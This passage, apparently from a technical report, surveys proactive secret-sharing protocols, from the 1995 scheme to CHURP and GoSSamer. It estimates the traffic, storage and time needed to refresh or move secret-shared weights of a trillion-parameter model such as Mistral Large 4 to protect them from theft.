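Such a path exists if the neighbours form an expander graph, a network in which any moderately sized set of servers has many more neighbours than members. For example, a network might have 1,000 servers with 22 neighbours each, and an intruder who can control any 400 servers in each epoch. If honest paths from the first epoch reach 300 servers, those servers have at least 702 neighbours between them. At most 400 of these are compromised, so honest paths reach at least 302 servers in the next epoch, and the same argument applies to each later epoch. Each server sends 22 messages per refresh instead of 999. Tolerating the compromise of 10% of servers takes 6 neighbours per server, and tolerating 70% takes 129.

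Like any plain additive sharing, this version is not robust. Falk and colleagues add robustness by arranging the servers in a grid. All the servers in a row act as copies of one server, and recipients accept the message sent by most of the copies. The copies must split their common share identically, so they generate their pieces from a shared seed, which the servers also renew at each refresh.

The drawback is a much lower threshold. An intruder with one server in every row can read every share, so a square grid can tolerate only about √n compromised servers. For example, with 10,000 servers in 100 rows and an intruder who controls at most 10 servers per epoch, the paper's formulas allow 6 neighbouring rows and 88 neighbouring columns. Each server then sends 528 messages. The 1995 scheme would tolerate 4,999 compromised servers, but each server would have to send 9,999 messages. Falk and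 colleagues argue that refreshes that need less communication permit shorter epochs, in which an intruder can compromise fewer servers.

### Costs and group sizes

The table gives the growth in total traffic per secret for one refresh or move. It leaves out constant factors, which can be large.

| Protocol | Traffic per secret | Compromised servers tolerated per epoch | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
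| Herzberg and colleagues, 1995 | n² | Fewer than n/2 | Messages arrive on time |
| Cachin and colleagues, 2002 | n⁴ | Fewer than n/3 | No deadlines |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2005 | Exponential in n | Fewer than n/3 | No deadlines |
| Schultz and colleagues, 2010 | n² or n⁴ | Fewer than n/3 | No deadlines |
| Baron and colleagues, 2014 (fixed group) | Constant, in large batches | Just below n/3 or n/2 | Messages arrive on time |
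| Baron and colleagues, 2015 (changing group) | Constant, in large batches | Just below n/3 or n/2 | Messages arrive on time |
| Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019 | n³/ℓ | n − 1 − √ℓ, but malicious servers can block it | Messages arrive on time |
| Falk and colleagues, 2023 (privacy only) | n | Any fixed fraction below 1 | Messages arrive on time |
| Falk and colleagues, 2023 (private and robust) | n, times the key length | About √(n/2) | Messages arrive on time |

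Baron and colleagues give n⁴ for Schultz's protocol, while Falk and colleagues give n per server, or n² in total. The figures may differ because only one paper counts the worst case, in which one coordinator after another fails. Falk and colleagues also give a higher figure for the 2014 scheme, n²/ℓ in total, which is what packing alone would achieve.

For three to ten servers, the constant factors matter more than the growth rates. To recover the weights after losing any t servers, the owner needs n to be at least 2t + ℓ, so three servers with t = 1 cannot use packing. If the servers are semi-honest, they can still get two masks from each exchange, which cuts the traffic from six numbers per weight to three.

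Ten semi-honest servers with t = 3 can pack four weights into each polynomial and get seven masks from each exchange. Each exchange of 90 numbers then refreshes 28 weights instead of one, or about three numbers per weight. If the servers also multiply packed values, they can pack only two weights into each polynomial, because they can recover a product from ten shares only if the original polynomials have degree 4 or less.

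The complete protocols need larger groups. The basic version of Baron and colleagues' 2014 protocol needs eight servers to tolerate one compromise, and using committees to raise its limit requires many more. The neighbour scheme saves nothing in a group of ten at a 40% threshold, because it requires each server to send to 22 others and there are only nine.

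## Frequently changing committees on open networks (2019 to 2026)

In the protocols described so far, an operator decides which servers hold the shares. A public blockchain, a record that thousands of computers maintain together, has no such operator, and anyone can join or leave at any time. Its users control their money with private keys, which they sometimes lose. *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that four million bitcoins, worth over $14 billion at the time, had become inaccessible because of lost keys. Many users therefore leave their keys with an exchange, which gives thieves a single place to attack. A committee of blockchain participants could hold shares of the keys instead.

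A committee on an open network loses members without warning, so its shares must often be handed to new members. It may also have hundreds of members, which rules out protocols whose traffic grows quickly with the number of members. In tests by Maram and colleagues, handing over one secret with Schultz's protocol took 5.3 GB of traffic for 100 members. The 2015 scheme by Baron and colleagues would need over 576 groups of 576 servers each to tolerate the compromise of a third of the servers. An attacker who finds out which participants hold the shares can also concentrate on those few.

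### The handover in CHURP

During a handover, an attacker may control t servers in the old committee and another t in the new one. Schultz and colleagues protected the secret with a separate mask for every new server. CHURP instead raises the number of shares needed to recover the secret, from t + 1 to 2t + 1, until the handover ends.

It uses a polynomial B(x, y) of degree t in x and 2t in y, and the secret is B(0, 0). Between handovers, server i holds a "full share", the polynomial B(i, y). At y = 0 this gives an ordinary Shamir share on a polynomial of degree t, so t + 1 servers can recover the secret. During a handover, server j holds a "reduced share", the polynomial B(x, j). At x = 0 this gives a point on a polynomial of degree 2t, so recovery takes 2t + 1 servers.

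Suppose three servers share the secret 7 with t = 1, modulo 17, using

B(x, y) = 7 + 14x + (2 + x)y + (3 + x)y².

Their full shares are 4 + 3y + 4y², 1 + 4y + 5y² and 15 + 5y + 6y². At y = 0 these give 4, 1 and 15, the shares from the earlier examples. Server 3 now leaves, and a new server takes over its position.

1. Servers 1 and 2 evaluate their full shares at y = 3 and send the results, 15 and 7, to the new server. The line through these two points, 6 + 9x, is its reduced share. Servers 1 and 2 get theirs in the same way, from values at y = 1 and y = 2.
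2. The servers generate shares of zero on a quadratic, much as in the 1995 refresh. Suppose these are 6, 14 and 7. Each server draws a random line that starts from its share of zero and adds the line to its reduced share.
3. Each server evaluates its new reduced share at x = 1, 2 and 3 and sends each result to the server at that position. Every server then has three points, which determine its new full share.

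| | Server 1 | Server 2 | New server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced share | 12 + 16x | 6 + 3x | 6 + 9x |
| Random line | 6 + 2x | 14 + 5x | 7 + 4x |
| New reduced share | 1 + x | 3 + 8x | 13 + 13x |
| New full share at y = 1, 2, 3 | 2, 11, 9 | 3, 2, 5 | 4, 10, 1 |
| New full share at y = 0 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

The bottom row lies on the line 7 + 9x, so any two servers can again recover the 7. The servers then erase the old full shares and the reduced shares.

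Suppose an intruder controlled both the server that left and its replacement, and so knows B(3, y) and B(x, 3). Adding c(x − 3)(y − 3) to B, for any number c, changes neither of these, because the product is zero whenever x or y is 3. But it changes the secret by 9c, so all 17 secrets remain possible. Maram and colleagues note that the temporary threshold also prevents the attack on the 1995 scheme in which an intruder present during a refresh updates an old stolen share.

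CHURP can also lower t, which adding zero cannot do by itself. To lower t by one, the old committee adds two virtual servers to the handover and publishes their shares. Anyone can use the published shares, so recovery takes fewer secret shares.

### The fast path and its fallbacks

The example assumes honest servers. To catch false values, CHURP uses KZG commitments, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg. A KZG commitment takes up 65 bytes whatever the degree of the polynomial, whereas Feldman's commitments grow with t. However, KZG needs a trusted setup, in which somebody draws a secret number, publishes values computed from it and then destroys the number. Anyone who keeps a copy can pass off false shares as correct.

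On the fast path, servers send shares directly to each other, and each writes only a 32-byte hash to the blockchain. They can detect a fault this way but can't identify the server responsible. If a check fails or a message is late, they switch to a slower path and send everything through the blockchain. All servers then receive the same messages, so they can identify and expel the one that cheated. Both paths tolerate fewer than n/2 compromised servers. Another check, which does not rely on KZG, tests whether the trusted setup has failed. If it has, the servers use a third path that tolerates fewer than n/3 compromised servers.

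More than 2t members of the old committee must stay for the handover to guarantee that it finishes. If 10 of 100 members might leave early, t can be at most 44 instead of 49. In a group of three with t = 1, all three members must stay.

Maram and colleagues tested the fast path on up to about 1,000 small cloud servers. With about 100 members, a handover took 2.92 seconds within one region and 4.54 seconds across North America, Asia and Europe, and the members sent each other 2.3 MB in total. With 1,001 members in one region, a handover took about three minutes. These are good results for a key, but the tests left out much of what makes open networks difficult. The membership never changed, a trusted machine stood in for the blockchain, and they did not test the fallbacks.

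*Storing and retrieving secrets on a blockchain* (2022) adapted this kind of handover to batches of secrets. Its committees release a secret to anyone who meets a stated condition, which has the same effect as the extractable witness encryption in Cojocaru and colleagues' scheme.

### Committees that nobody can identify

CHURP assumes that at most t members of each committee are compromised, but does not ensure it. If a blockchain has a million participants, an attacker able to compromise 1% of them could compromise 10,000, more than enough to take over a whole committee of 100.

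*Can a Public Blockchain Keep a Secret?* (Benhamouda, Gentry and colleagues, 2020) proposed keeping committee members' identities secret until they have passed on their shares. This makes the handover difficult, because the old members must send shares to people they cannot identify.

A second committee, the nominators, solves this. Participants find out through a private lottery whether they are nominators, and can later prove that they won. Each nominator picks a random participant as a future shareholder and creates a new key pair for that person. The nominator encrypts the private key so that only the nominee can read it, posts the ciphertext on the blockchain with the public key, and erases its own copy of the private key. The encryption hides whom the message is for, so participants must try to decrypt every such message to find out whether they were chosen.

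To reshare the secret, each current shareholder then splits its share, encrypts one piece under each new public key and adds a proof that the pieces are correct. Each member posts only once. Because posting reveals the sender, the member first erases its share and the keys that could decrypt that share, so an attacker who breaks in afterwards finds nothing useful.

This requires more than 71% of all participants to be honest. Suppose an attacker controls a quarter of them. About a quarter of the nominators are then compromised and will choose accomplices. The other three quarters choose at random and pick a compromised participant a quarter of the time, which adds nearly 19% of the seats, for a total of about 44%. In general, an attacker who controls a fraction f of the participants gets 2f − f² of the seats, which reaches half at f = 29%.

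The committee must also be large enough that an unlucky draw is practically impossible. Benhamouda and colleagues calculate sizes for which the chance of the attacker learning the secret is at most one in 2¹²⁸:

| Participants compromised | Expected committee size | Shares needed to recover the secret |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 889 | 425 |
| 10% | 1,556 | 788 |
| 15% | 3,068 | 1,590 |
| 20% | 7,759 | 4,028 |
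| 25% | 38,557 | 19,727 |

One person can join an open network under many names, so the lottery must give seats in proportion to the money or computing power participants hold. The committee must also pass the secret on after every use, because using the secret reveals who held it.

### Handovers without deadlines

CHURP's fast path needs messages to arrive on time for a few minutes per epoch. The 2002 protocol by Cachin and colleagues has no deadlines, but its total traffic grows with n⁴. Yan, Xia and Devadas reduced this to roughly n³ in 2022 with Shanrang. *Long Live The Honey Badger* (Yurek, Xiang and colleagues) states that Shanrang tolerates fewer than n/4 compromised members, so a group with t = 1 needs five servers instead of four. Shanrang also falls back on deadlines when members misbehave.

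Yurek and colleagues published asynchronous protocols in 2023 that work as long as fewer than n/3 members are compromised. Their traffic grows no faster when members misbehave. The first protocol builds on the 2002 protocol, in which a sharing that reaches one honest server eventually reaches them all. A server votes to use a set of sharings only once it has received its pieces from all of them, so the committee cannot choose a sharing that never finishes.

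This protocol also sets separate limits on how many servers may be malicious and how many an intruder may read. With ten servers, three may be malicious and the intruder may read three more, because recovery can require up to seven shares. This suits protecting weights from theft, but the extra protection is slow. In a test with ten members, one member needed 7,687 seconds of computing to receive 1,000 secrets and pass them on, compared with 24 seconds for the fastest of the three protocols, which lacks this protection.

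The faster protocol works in batches, using random numbers that both committees hold in shares. Suppose the old committee shares the secret 7 on the line 7 + 14x, modulo 17. Both committees also share the random number 12, the old one on 12 + 5x and the new one on 12 + 6x. The old servers add their two shares, which gives points on 2 + 2x, and reveal only the masked secret, 2. Each new server subtracts its share of 12 from 2. At positions 1 to 4 this gives the new shares 1, 12, 6 and 0, which lie on 7 + 11x. The two lines for 12 are unrelated except that they encode the same number, so an old share and a new share cannot be combined to recover the secret, as they can in the unsafe use of Baron and colleagues' masks.

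Passing on 1,000 secrets this way took each member 13 seconds of computing with committees of four and 62 seconds with committees of 31. Yurek and colleagues ran all the members on one laptop and argued that network delays would matter less than computing time.

### Newer protocols

Xing, Liu and colleagues found in *GoSSamer* that the traffic between committees in this protocol still grows with n² per secret, because every old server sends every masked number to every new server. They instead treat t + 1 masked numbers as values of one polynomial. The old servers exchange values so that each holds one point on the polynomial, and each then sends only that point to the new servers. With committees of 31 and t = 10, about 87 numbers per secret pass between the committees instead of 961.

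GoSSamer also replaces commitments with hash functions and symmetric encryption, which are faster and should withstand quantum computers. To check that a dealer gave both committees the same random numbers, each committee reveals a random combination of them, masked by one extra random number, and the committees compare results. In tests on cloud servers, handing over 30,000 secrets between committees of 31 took 71.8 seconds, compared with 1,417.9 seconds for Yurek and colleagues' protocol. With committees of ten, GoSSamer moved 1,994 keys per second and the older protocol moved 85. Both protocols tolerate the compromise of fewer than a third of a committee's members.

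Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Asynchronous Dynamic-committee Proactive Secret Sharing*, claim the first asynchronous protocol in which the number of messages always grows with n² rather than n³, given a trusted setup. Li, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Dynamic Verifiable Secret Sharing and its Application to DPSS*, argue that protocols with deadlines require the membership to stay fixed during a handover, which cannot be guaranteed on an open network.

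### What suits a few known data centres

A blockchain key is a few dozen bytes long, so almost any computer can hold a share of it. A host for a secret-shared model needs terabytes of storage, accelerators and fast links to the other hosts. Few organisations have these, and the model's owner will know those few. The volunteer network that Long and colleagues studied avoids these requirements only because it does not secret-share the weights.

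When only a few hosts hold shares, drawing them at random does more harm than good, and the owner is better off choosing them carefully and keeping them. Suppose one in ten possible hosts is compromised, and the owner draws three at random every week, any two of which can recover the weights. The chance that at least two are compromised is 2.8% in any week, but about 77% over a year of independent draws. A blockchain avoids this by drawing hundreds of members. But if each of 889 members held a Shamir share of a one-terabyte model, they would store 889 terabytes between them and would have to run the model together.

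Model hosts can't rely on anonymity either. If there are only ten possible hosts, an attacker can watch or attack all of them, and hosts that run a model by MPC exchange messages constantly. Under Benhamouda and colleagues' rule of moving the secret after every use, hosts would have to move the whole model after every answer.

CHURP's two-variable polynomials reduce traffic in large committees, but using them for weights takes a lot of storage and traffic. With t = 1, a full share is three numbers with a proof for each, about nine times the size of the secret. A handover between three servers takes about 3,000 bytes for each 32-byte secret, or 94 times its size, by Maram and colleagues' formula. Batching helps a great deal, but handing over a terabyte of weights in 32-byte blocks would still take about six months at GoSSamer's rate for ten members. More processors would shorten this, since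 the blocks are independent.

GoSSamer's method of moving a batch is still the most useful one to follow for model weights. It avoids the large proofs and reduces traffic between committees, even small ones. With four servers in each committee and t = 1, the old committee sends the new one eight numbers per block instead of 16. The random numbers don't depend on the weights, so the servers can prepare them earlier in the same epoch.

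Data centres can also divide traffic as CHURP does, sending the shares over private links and posting only hashes to a log that all of them can read. But CHURP's fallback, which sends everything through the shared record, would be impractical for terabytes. Maram and colleagues reported that writing to Ethereum, a large public blockchain, cost hundreds of dollars per megabyte in 2019. A data centre could instead repeat only the batch that failed, with checks that identify the culprit. Sharma and Srivastava provide such a check for keys, in which each old server proves that it is resharing its certified share.

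Fixed membership, which Li, Zou and colleagues criticise, is no problem for an owner who schedules server replacements. Servers can also meet deadlines more easily over private links, although an attacker can still flood a site with traffic. Benhamouda and colleagues expect such attacks to take effect almost at once, while breaking into another machine usually takes longer. An asynchronous protocol can wait until the flood ends, but most need at least four servers to tolerate one compromised server (t = 1). Levrat, Rambaud and Urban (*Breaking the t < n/3 Consensus Bound*, 2022) propose asynchronous handovers that need only an honest majority, a condition that three servers would meet with one compromised.

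## What refresh costs for the weights of a large model

Refreshing a signing key takes almost no work, but a large model can have a trillion weights to refresh. For example, the French company Mistral lists Mistral Large 4 at 1.05 trillion parameters (weights), of which the model uses 52 billion for any one token (Mistral, 2026).

*Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company published the weights on 29 October 2026, so nobody needs to guard this model against theft. It can stand in for models of similar size whose owners keep the weights secret. The sizes and times given for it here are calculated from the parameter count, not measured.

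### The size of a share

At 16 bits each, 1.05 trillion weights take up 2.1 TB. Shares for MPC are larger because MPC systems multiply each weight by a power of two, round it to a whole number, and leave spare digits so that products do not overflow. At 8 bytes per number, a common choice, each server's share is 8.4 TB. With replicated sharing on three servers, each server holds two of the three summands, which take up 16.8 TB.

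An owner who only wants to store the model, and will rebuild it before use, can split each weight into 2-byte shares that add up to it modulo 65,536. Each share of the whole model is then 2.1 TB, and the transfers described below also shrink by a factor of four.

### Sending the updates in full

In the 1995 protocol, every server sends every other server one number per weight. With three servers, each sends 16.8 TB and receives the same amount. At 400 Gbit/s, a link speed used inside modern AI data centres, the transfer takes about 5.6 minutes if nothing else uses the link. At 10 Gbit/s, it takes 3.7 hours.

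*High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) describes a system for running models on packed shares and tests it at 10 Gbit/s for a local network and 100 Mbit/s for servers far apart. At the slower speed, one refresh of Large 4 would take over two weeks, so a weekly schedule would be impossible.

| Servers | Each server sends | All servers together | At 400 Gbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s |
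|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.8 TB | 50.4 TB | 5.6 minutes | 3.7 hours | 16 days |
| 5 | 33.6 TB | 168 TB | 11 minutes | 7.5 hours | 31 days |
| 7 | 50.4 TB | 353 TB | 17 minutes | 11 hours | 47 days |
| 10 | 75.6 TB | 756 TB | 25 minutes | 17 hours | 70 days |

The batching methods described earlier slow this growth if the servers are semi-honest. Three servers that get two masks from each exchange send 8.4 TB each. Ten servers with t = 3 that also pack four weights into each polynomial send 2.7 TB each, which takes 36 minutes at 10 Gbit/s.

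### Storage and the switch to new shares

Keeping the old share until the switch doubles the storage, to 16.8 TB per server or 33.6 TB in replicated form.

The servers can avoid most of this by refreshing one block at a time and erasing the old version of each block before starting the next. A crash halfway through would leave a server with a mixture of old and new blocks, so each block needs a label with its epoch, and the servers must refuse to combine blocks with different labels.

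After the switch, a server must also erase the zero shares it received, as Sharma and Srivastava specify for their short keys. For Large 4, these total 16.8 TB per server. It is safer to add them to the share as they arrive and never write them to disk.

If the model is in service, the accelerators also hold shares. Holding 8.4 TB takes 30 accelerators with 288 GB of memory each, and holding both the old and new shares takes 59. But each layer's shares are independent of the others', so the servers can coordinate to switch to the new shares one layer at a time, between tokens. This keeps the model in service, and each server needs spare memory for only one layer.

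Frequent refreshes also wear out drives. An hourly refresh writes 202 TB a day to each server's storage. If that storage has just enough room for two versions, it is rewritten in full 12 times a day. Manufacturers commonly rate data-centre drives for one to three full rewrites a day. A daily refresh rewrites half the storage each day.

### Checking a trillion updates

Checks against malicious servers can use more storage and bandwidth than the refresh itself. Feldman's commitments take about 32 bytes each in a compact modern form, and the shares must then use numbers of about the same length. If every weight has its own polynomial, a share of Large 4 grows from 8.4 TB to 33.6 TB. With t = 1, each server would also have to broadcast 33.6 TB of commitments at every refresh.

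Checking a random combination of the updates takes far less work than checking each one. GoSSamer uses a similar check when it moves secrets between committees. Suppose the servers work modulo 17 and server 2 must deal zero polynomials for two weights. It deals 5x for the first but 1 + 3x for the second, which would change the second weight. It must also deal an extra zero polynomial as a mask, and it picks 2x.

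Once the servers have all received their values, they jointly draw two public random multipliers, say 4 and 6. Each server multiplies its value for the first weight by 4 and its value for the second by 6, adds both products to its value of the mask, and publishes the sum. Servers 1, 2 and 3 publish 12, 1 and 7. These lie on the line 6 + 6x, which equals 6 at x = 0 when it should equal 0. The mask keeps the published numbers from revealing the updates.

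The false polynomial would have passed only if the second multiplier had been 0, a chance of one in 17. With 8-byte numbers and a prime modulus, the chance is about one in 10¹⁹, however many weights the check covers. The servers read their updates once and publish one number per dealer. If the check fails, they can repeat it on half the weights, then a quarter, and so on, until they find the disputed number after about 40 rounds. They can then settle the dispute as in the 1995 protocol.

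### Replacing the updates with a seed

The servers can avoid nearly all the traffic if they accept a weaker guarantee. *DDH-based schemes for multi-party Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes the starting point, which is a way to shorten additive shares. A dealer who shares a long list of numbers among p servers can give p − 1 of them each a seed, a short random key that a pseudorandom generator stretches into a long random-looking list. Only the last server needs a full-length share, chosen so that all the shares add up to the original list. If the dealer is one of the servers, it can keep the long share and send only seeds.

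A refresh is a sharing of zero, so two servers can use the same idea. Suppose they hold the secret 7 as additive shares 5 and 2, modulo 17.

1. Each server sends the other 32 random bytes over an encrypted link, and both hash the two strings together to get the same seed.
2. Each server expands the seed. Suppose the number it gives for this weight is 9.
3. Server 1 adds 9 to its share and gets 14. Server 2 subtracts 9 from its share and gets −7, or 10.
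4. Both erase the seed, the random strings and their old shares.

The new shares add up to 24, which is 7 modulo 17. To refresh all of Large 4, the servers expand the same seed into 1.05 trillion numbers. They exchange 64 bytes in total, plus the encrypted link's overhead. Sending the numbers themselves would take 8.4 TB.

The remaining work is local. If one processor core generates 4 GB of pseudorandom numbers per second, expanding the seeds takes 35 minutes on one core or about half a minute on 64. Reading the old share from disk while writing the new one takes 14 minutes at 10 GB per second in each direction. Both methods have to rewrite the share, so on a fast network a refresh with seeds may finish no sooner than one with full updates, and seeds help most when the servers are far apart.

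### Which break-ins the seed method survives

With two servers, an intruder can read one server in each epoch, even a different one each time, without learning the weights. As in the 1995 scheme, a server read during a refresh counts as read in both epochs. In the example, an intruder who has server 1's old share, 5, and server 2's new share, 10, gets a sum of 15 instead of 7. The sum is wrong because of the 9, which the intruder has no practical way to work out without the seed.

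The secrecy of the weights depends on the generator that expands the seed. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every seed until plausible weights appeared, whereas full-length random updates would reveal nothing even to that attacker. Both servers must also follow the protocol. If server 2 expands a different seed from server 1, it ruins the model, and nobody can repair it with only two additive shares.

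The seed must be fresh in every epoch. An intruder who copied a master key could compute every later seed derived from it, so the servers cannot safely avoid further communication by agreeing on such a key once. Reusing one seed is also unsafe. An intruder who reads server 1 before and after a refresh sees its share go from 5 to 14 and learns that the update is 9. If the next refresh uses 9 again, the intruder can update old shares without having seen that refresh.

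The servers must also erase the seed, since anyone who finds it can turn a new share back into the old one, just as they could with a log of the updates. *Efficient Private Distributed Computation on Unbounded Input Streams* (2012), which uses generators in a related way, explicitly assumes that the servers securely erase old seeds after use, so an intruder never sees them. Erasing a 32-byte seed is easier than erasing terabytes of updates, but the servers must still erase the old share as well.

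Server 1 also can't save storage by keeping seeds in place of its share after a refresh, because it must erase its old share. At the first sharing, it could store a seed and expand it into its 8.4 TB share when needed. After a refresh, its share is the sum of two expansions, but if it kept both seeds, the first could still be used to regenerate the old share. Server 1 therefore has to store the sum in full and delete the first seed.

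### Seeds for larger groups

With more than two servers and additive sharing, each pair can agree on its own seed, and one server adds the seed's expansion to its share while the other subtracts it. Suppose three servers hold 5, 11 and 8, and the seeds expand to 4 for servers 1 and 2, 6 for servers 1 and 3, and 9 for servers 2 and 3. The new shares are 5 + 4 + 6 = 15, 11 − 4 + 9 = 16 and 8 − 6 − 9 = −7, which is 10 modulo 17. The old and new shares both add up to 7 modulo 17. The secret stays hidden even if an intruder reads all but one of the servers in each epoch, but as always with additive sharing, losing one share destroys the secret.

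Shamir shares with t = 1 need only one seed, which all the servers know. In the example from the 1995 scheme, three servers held 10, 13 and 16. If the seed expands to 11, server 1 adds 11, server 2 adds 22 and server 3 adds 33. They get 4, 1 and 15, the same shares as when each server drew its own line and sent out the values.

With t = 1, all the servers can safely use the same seed, because any server can already compute the others' updates from its own. A server compromised during the refresh counts toward the limit of one compromised server in both epochs, so the intruder has no share from another server to combine with the one it holds. Replicated sharing on three servers works the same way. The seed supplies random updates for two of the summands, and the update for the third cancels them.

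A higher threshold requires more seeds. Each seed goes to all but a particular set of t − 1 servers. The servers that hold it multiply its expansion by a polynomial that is zero at x = 0 and at the positions of the servers without it, so those servers need no update from that seed. Cryptographers call this pseudorandom zero sharing.

Take the five servers with t = 2 from the resharing example, which hold 9, 0, 14, 0 and 9. There are five seeds, and server j lacks the jth. If they expand to 2, 1, 3, 1 and 4, the combined update is

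2x(x − 1) + x(x − 2) + 3x(x − 3) + x(x − 4) + 4x(x − 5),

which is 11x² + 14x modulo 17. Server 1 cannot compute the first term in general, but at x = 1 that term is zero. The new shares are 0, 4, 2, 11 and 14, and any three of them still give 7.

There is one seed for each way to choose t − 1 servers out of n. The number of seeds grows quickly with n when t stays close to half of n, and each server has to expand most of them to the full length of the model.

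| Servers | t | Seeds | Seeds each server expands | Processor time per server for Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 35 core-minutes |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2.3 core-hours |
| 7 | 3 | 21 | 15 | 8.8 core-hours |
| 10 | 4 | 120 | 84 | 49 core-hours |
| 21 | 10 | 293,930 | 167,960 | 11 core-years |

The times again assume 4 GB per second per core. With 64 cores, ten servers would need about 46 minutes, which is manageable. Twenty-one servers would need more than two months, so full-length updates in batches would work better.

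Because no server sends updates to any other, a malicious server cannot insert a false value into another server's share. It could still give different servers different versions of a seed, so the servers should compare hashes of the seeds before using them. A server can also corrupt its own share, so the repair procedure is still necessary.

### Stealing 32 bytes instead of terabytes

Seeds make it easier for an intruder to keep a stolen share up to date. Suppose an intruder spends March copying server 1's 8.4 TB share before the operator removes them. The next refresh should make the copy useless, but if the intruder gets back onto server 1 for a second during the refresh and takes the seed, they can expand it on their own computer and update the copy. By doing this at every refresh, they can keep the copy current for years, and they need only one more share to recover the weights. With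 full-length updates, they would have to transfer another 8.4 TB each time, which an operator watching outgoing traffic would be far more likely to notice.

The formal guarantee is the same in both cases, but in practice the seed, like the key to an encrypted share, removes the protection that comes from the size of the weights.

An operator can combine the two methods, for example by refreshing with seeds every day and doing a full exchange every month. An intruder who relies on stolen seeds would then have to copy at least one full-length set of updates a month, or the share itself.

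### Moving to new servers

Seeds cannot replace the transfer to a new committee, because the new servers start with no data about the weights. To move Large 4 from three servers to three others with t = 1, two of the old servers reshare their shares. Each sends three pieces of 8.4 TB, so together they send 50.4 TB. Each can send a seed in place of one piece, because that piece and the server's own share determine the line that gives the other two. This lowers the total to 33.6 TB, or 16.8 TB from each of the two servers, which takes 3.7 hours at 10 Gbit/s.

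Replacing a single server requires less data transfer. With the masked repair from the 1995 scheme, each of the two remaining servers sends the replacement 8.4 TB, and they can generate the mask from a common seed instead of sending each other large amounts of data. An operator can therefore refresh often with seeds and make large transfers only when machines change.

### Sharing only the key

In *Compressing Cryptographic Resources*, Gilboa and Ishai describe the overhead of refreshing a large file as that of sharing a "long zero". They write that one way to avoid this overhead is to encrypt the file, spread the ciphertext among the servers without further secrecy, and proactively share only the key.

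For Large 4, the encrypted weights take 2.1 TB and the key takes 32 bytes. In the 1995 protocol, three servers sharing the key would each send 64 bytes per refresh, not counting commitments and signatures. They could refresh every minute over any network.

Gilboa and Ishai see two drawbacks to sharing only the key. In a straightforward version, reading or changing part of the file exposes the key to all of it. An owner could reduce this problem by giving each layer its own key, which would still mean only a few hundred short secrets. The second drawback, which is harder to avoid, is that some protocols, including MPC on the weights, need shares of the unencrypted data. Servers that hold shares of a key would have to decrypt the weights inside the MPC before every use, on top of running the model. Otherwise, every machine that runs the model holds the complete weights, and refreshing the key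 doesn't protect them there.

A refresh also leaves the key unchanged. If the key leaks once from a machine that used it, the owner must re-encrypt the weights under a new key, and the leaked key will still decrypt any copy of the old encrypted file that an intruder has kept.

Geihs and Buchmann (2018), in *ELSA*, give another reason to share the data itself. An owner can renew a digital signature before it becomes weak, but cannot renew the secrecy of an encrypted file that somebody has already copied. The thief can keep the copy until someone breaks the cipher. They were designing archives for health records and government documents, which may have to stay secret for a century. Weights lose value much sooner as better models appear, so this reason matters less for them.

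Geihs and Buchmann tested their archive on 12,000 records of 10 kB each, added over a simulated 100 years. Four servers held Shamir shares that were replaced every five years, and any three shares could recover the data. The simulation took 24 minutes on one quad-core computer, compared with 6.81 hours for LINCOS, the best earlier system. Most of the gain came from proving the age and integrity of all the records with one timestamp instead of thousands. In the simulated year 2116, renewing the timestamps took 0.34 seconds instead of almost 22 minutes. Each server ended up with 748 MB, about six times the size of the records.

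The experiment is limited evidence about refreshing a large archive because its 12,000 records total only 120 MB, a seventy-thousandth of one share of Large 4. The data's owner also carried out each resharing centrally, which avoids the traffic between servers that dominates a distributed refresh but puts all the data on one machine every five years.

### Refresh cost and serving cost

An owner who splits the weights themselves into shares will usually want to run the model on those shares, which takes far more resources than refreshing them. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on hosted language models up to June 2026, reports that PUMA, an MPC system for three parties, runs a model with 7 billion parameters at about five minutes per token. Most tests of such systems stop at the scale of BERT, whose basic version has 110 million parameters.

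At 8 bytes per number, a share of the 7-billion-parameter model is 56 GB. To refresh the shares with full updates, each of three servers would send 112 GB, which takes 90 seconds at 10 Gbit/s. That is less than a third of the time PUMA needs to generate one token. Mistral sells a million output tokens from Large 4 for $2.10. Generating that many one after another at PUMA's speed would take more than nine years.

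Extending that speed to Large 4 gives only a rough estimate, because MPC time does not grow exactly in proportion to model size. Scaled to the 52 billion weights that Large 4 uses per token, the time per token would be about 37 minutes, so a 3.7-hour refresh would take as long as six tokens. This assumes that the servers can see which parts of the model each token needs. If that choice must be hidden from them, they may need to run all 1.05 trillion weights, and a token would take half a day.

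Newer protocols are faster, but many of their results compare them with earlier systems on small models. Zhao and Fang make softmax, one of the slow steps in a transformer, more than five times as fast, and two other steps about twice as fast. Li and colleagues cut running time by a factor of 1.5 to 4.3 on slow networks. *FuseFSS* runs BERT and GPT-style models 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as the best earlier system of its type.

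*SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) guards against malicious servers with traffic that grows in proportion to the number of servers. In earlier frameworks, traffic grew with the square of that number for steps other than plain additions and multiplications. The reported running times are up to 18.9 times shorter than those of existing frameworks. Even if all these gains could be multiplied together, which is unlikely because they overlap, serving a trillion-parameter model would still be much slower than customers expect.

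Much larger models become practical when the servers are allowed to see the weights. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a protocol that scales to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and adds no work for the servers beyond running the model normally. Two servers answer a customer's question, and neither learns the question as long as they do not collude. But both hold the complete weights, so the protocol does not protect against weight theft.

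Secret-sharing only part of a model is a possible compromise. In *SPRINT*, Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann start from a public model, RoBERTa, and train a small add-on (an adapter) on private data. They secret-share only the adapter and leave about 99% of the parameters readable, so each server can do most of the multiplications alone. This made MPC up to 1.6 times as fast as a leading earlier system. The gain is modest because steps other than plain additions and multiplications still need MPC, and these take up to 75% of the running time.

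The saving on refresh is much larger. If a company adapted Large 4 in this way and the private part was 1% of the weights, each share would be 84 GB. Three servers could refresh it with full updates in just over two minutes at 10 Gbit/s, or in under four hours at 100 Mbit/s. This approach suits a company that only needs to protect what it added to an open model, but doesn't help a developer that has to protect the base model.

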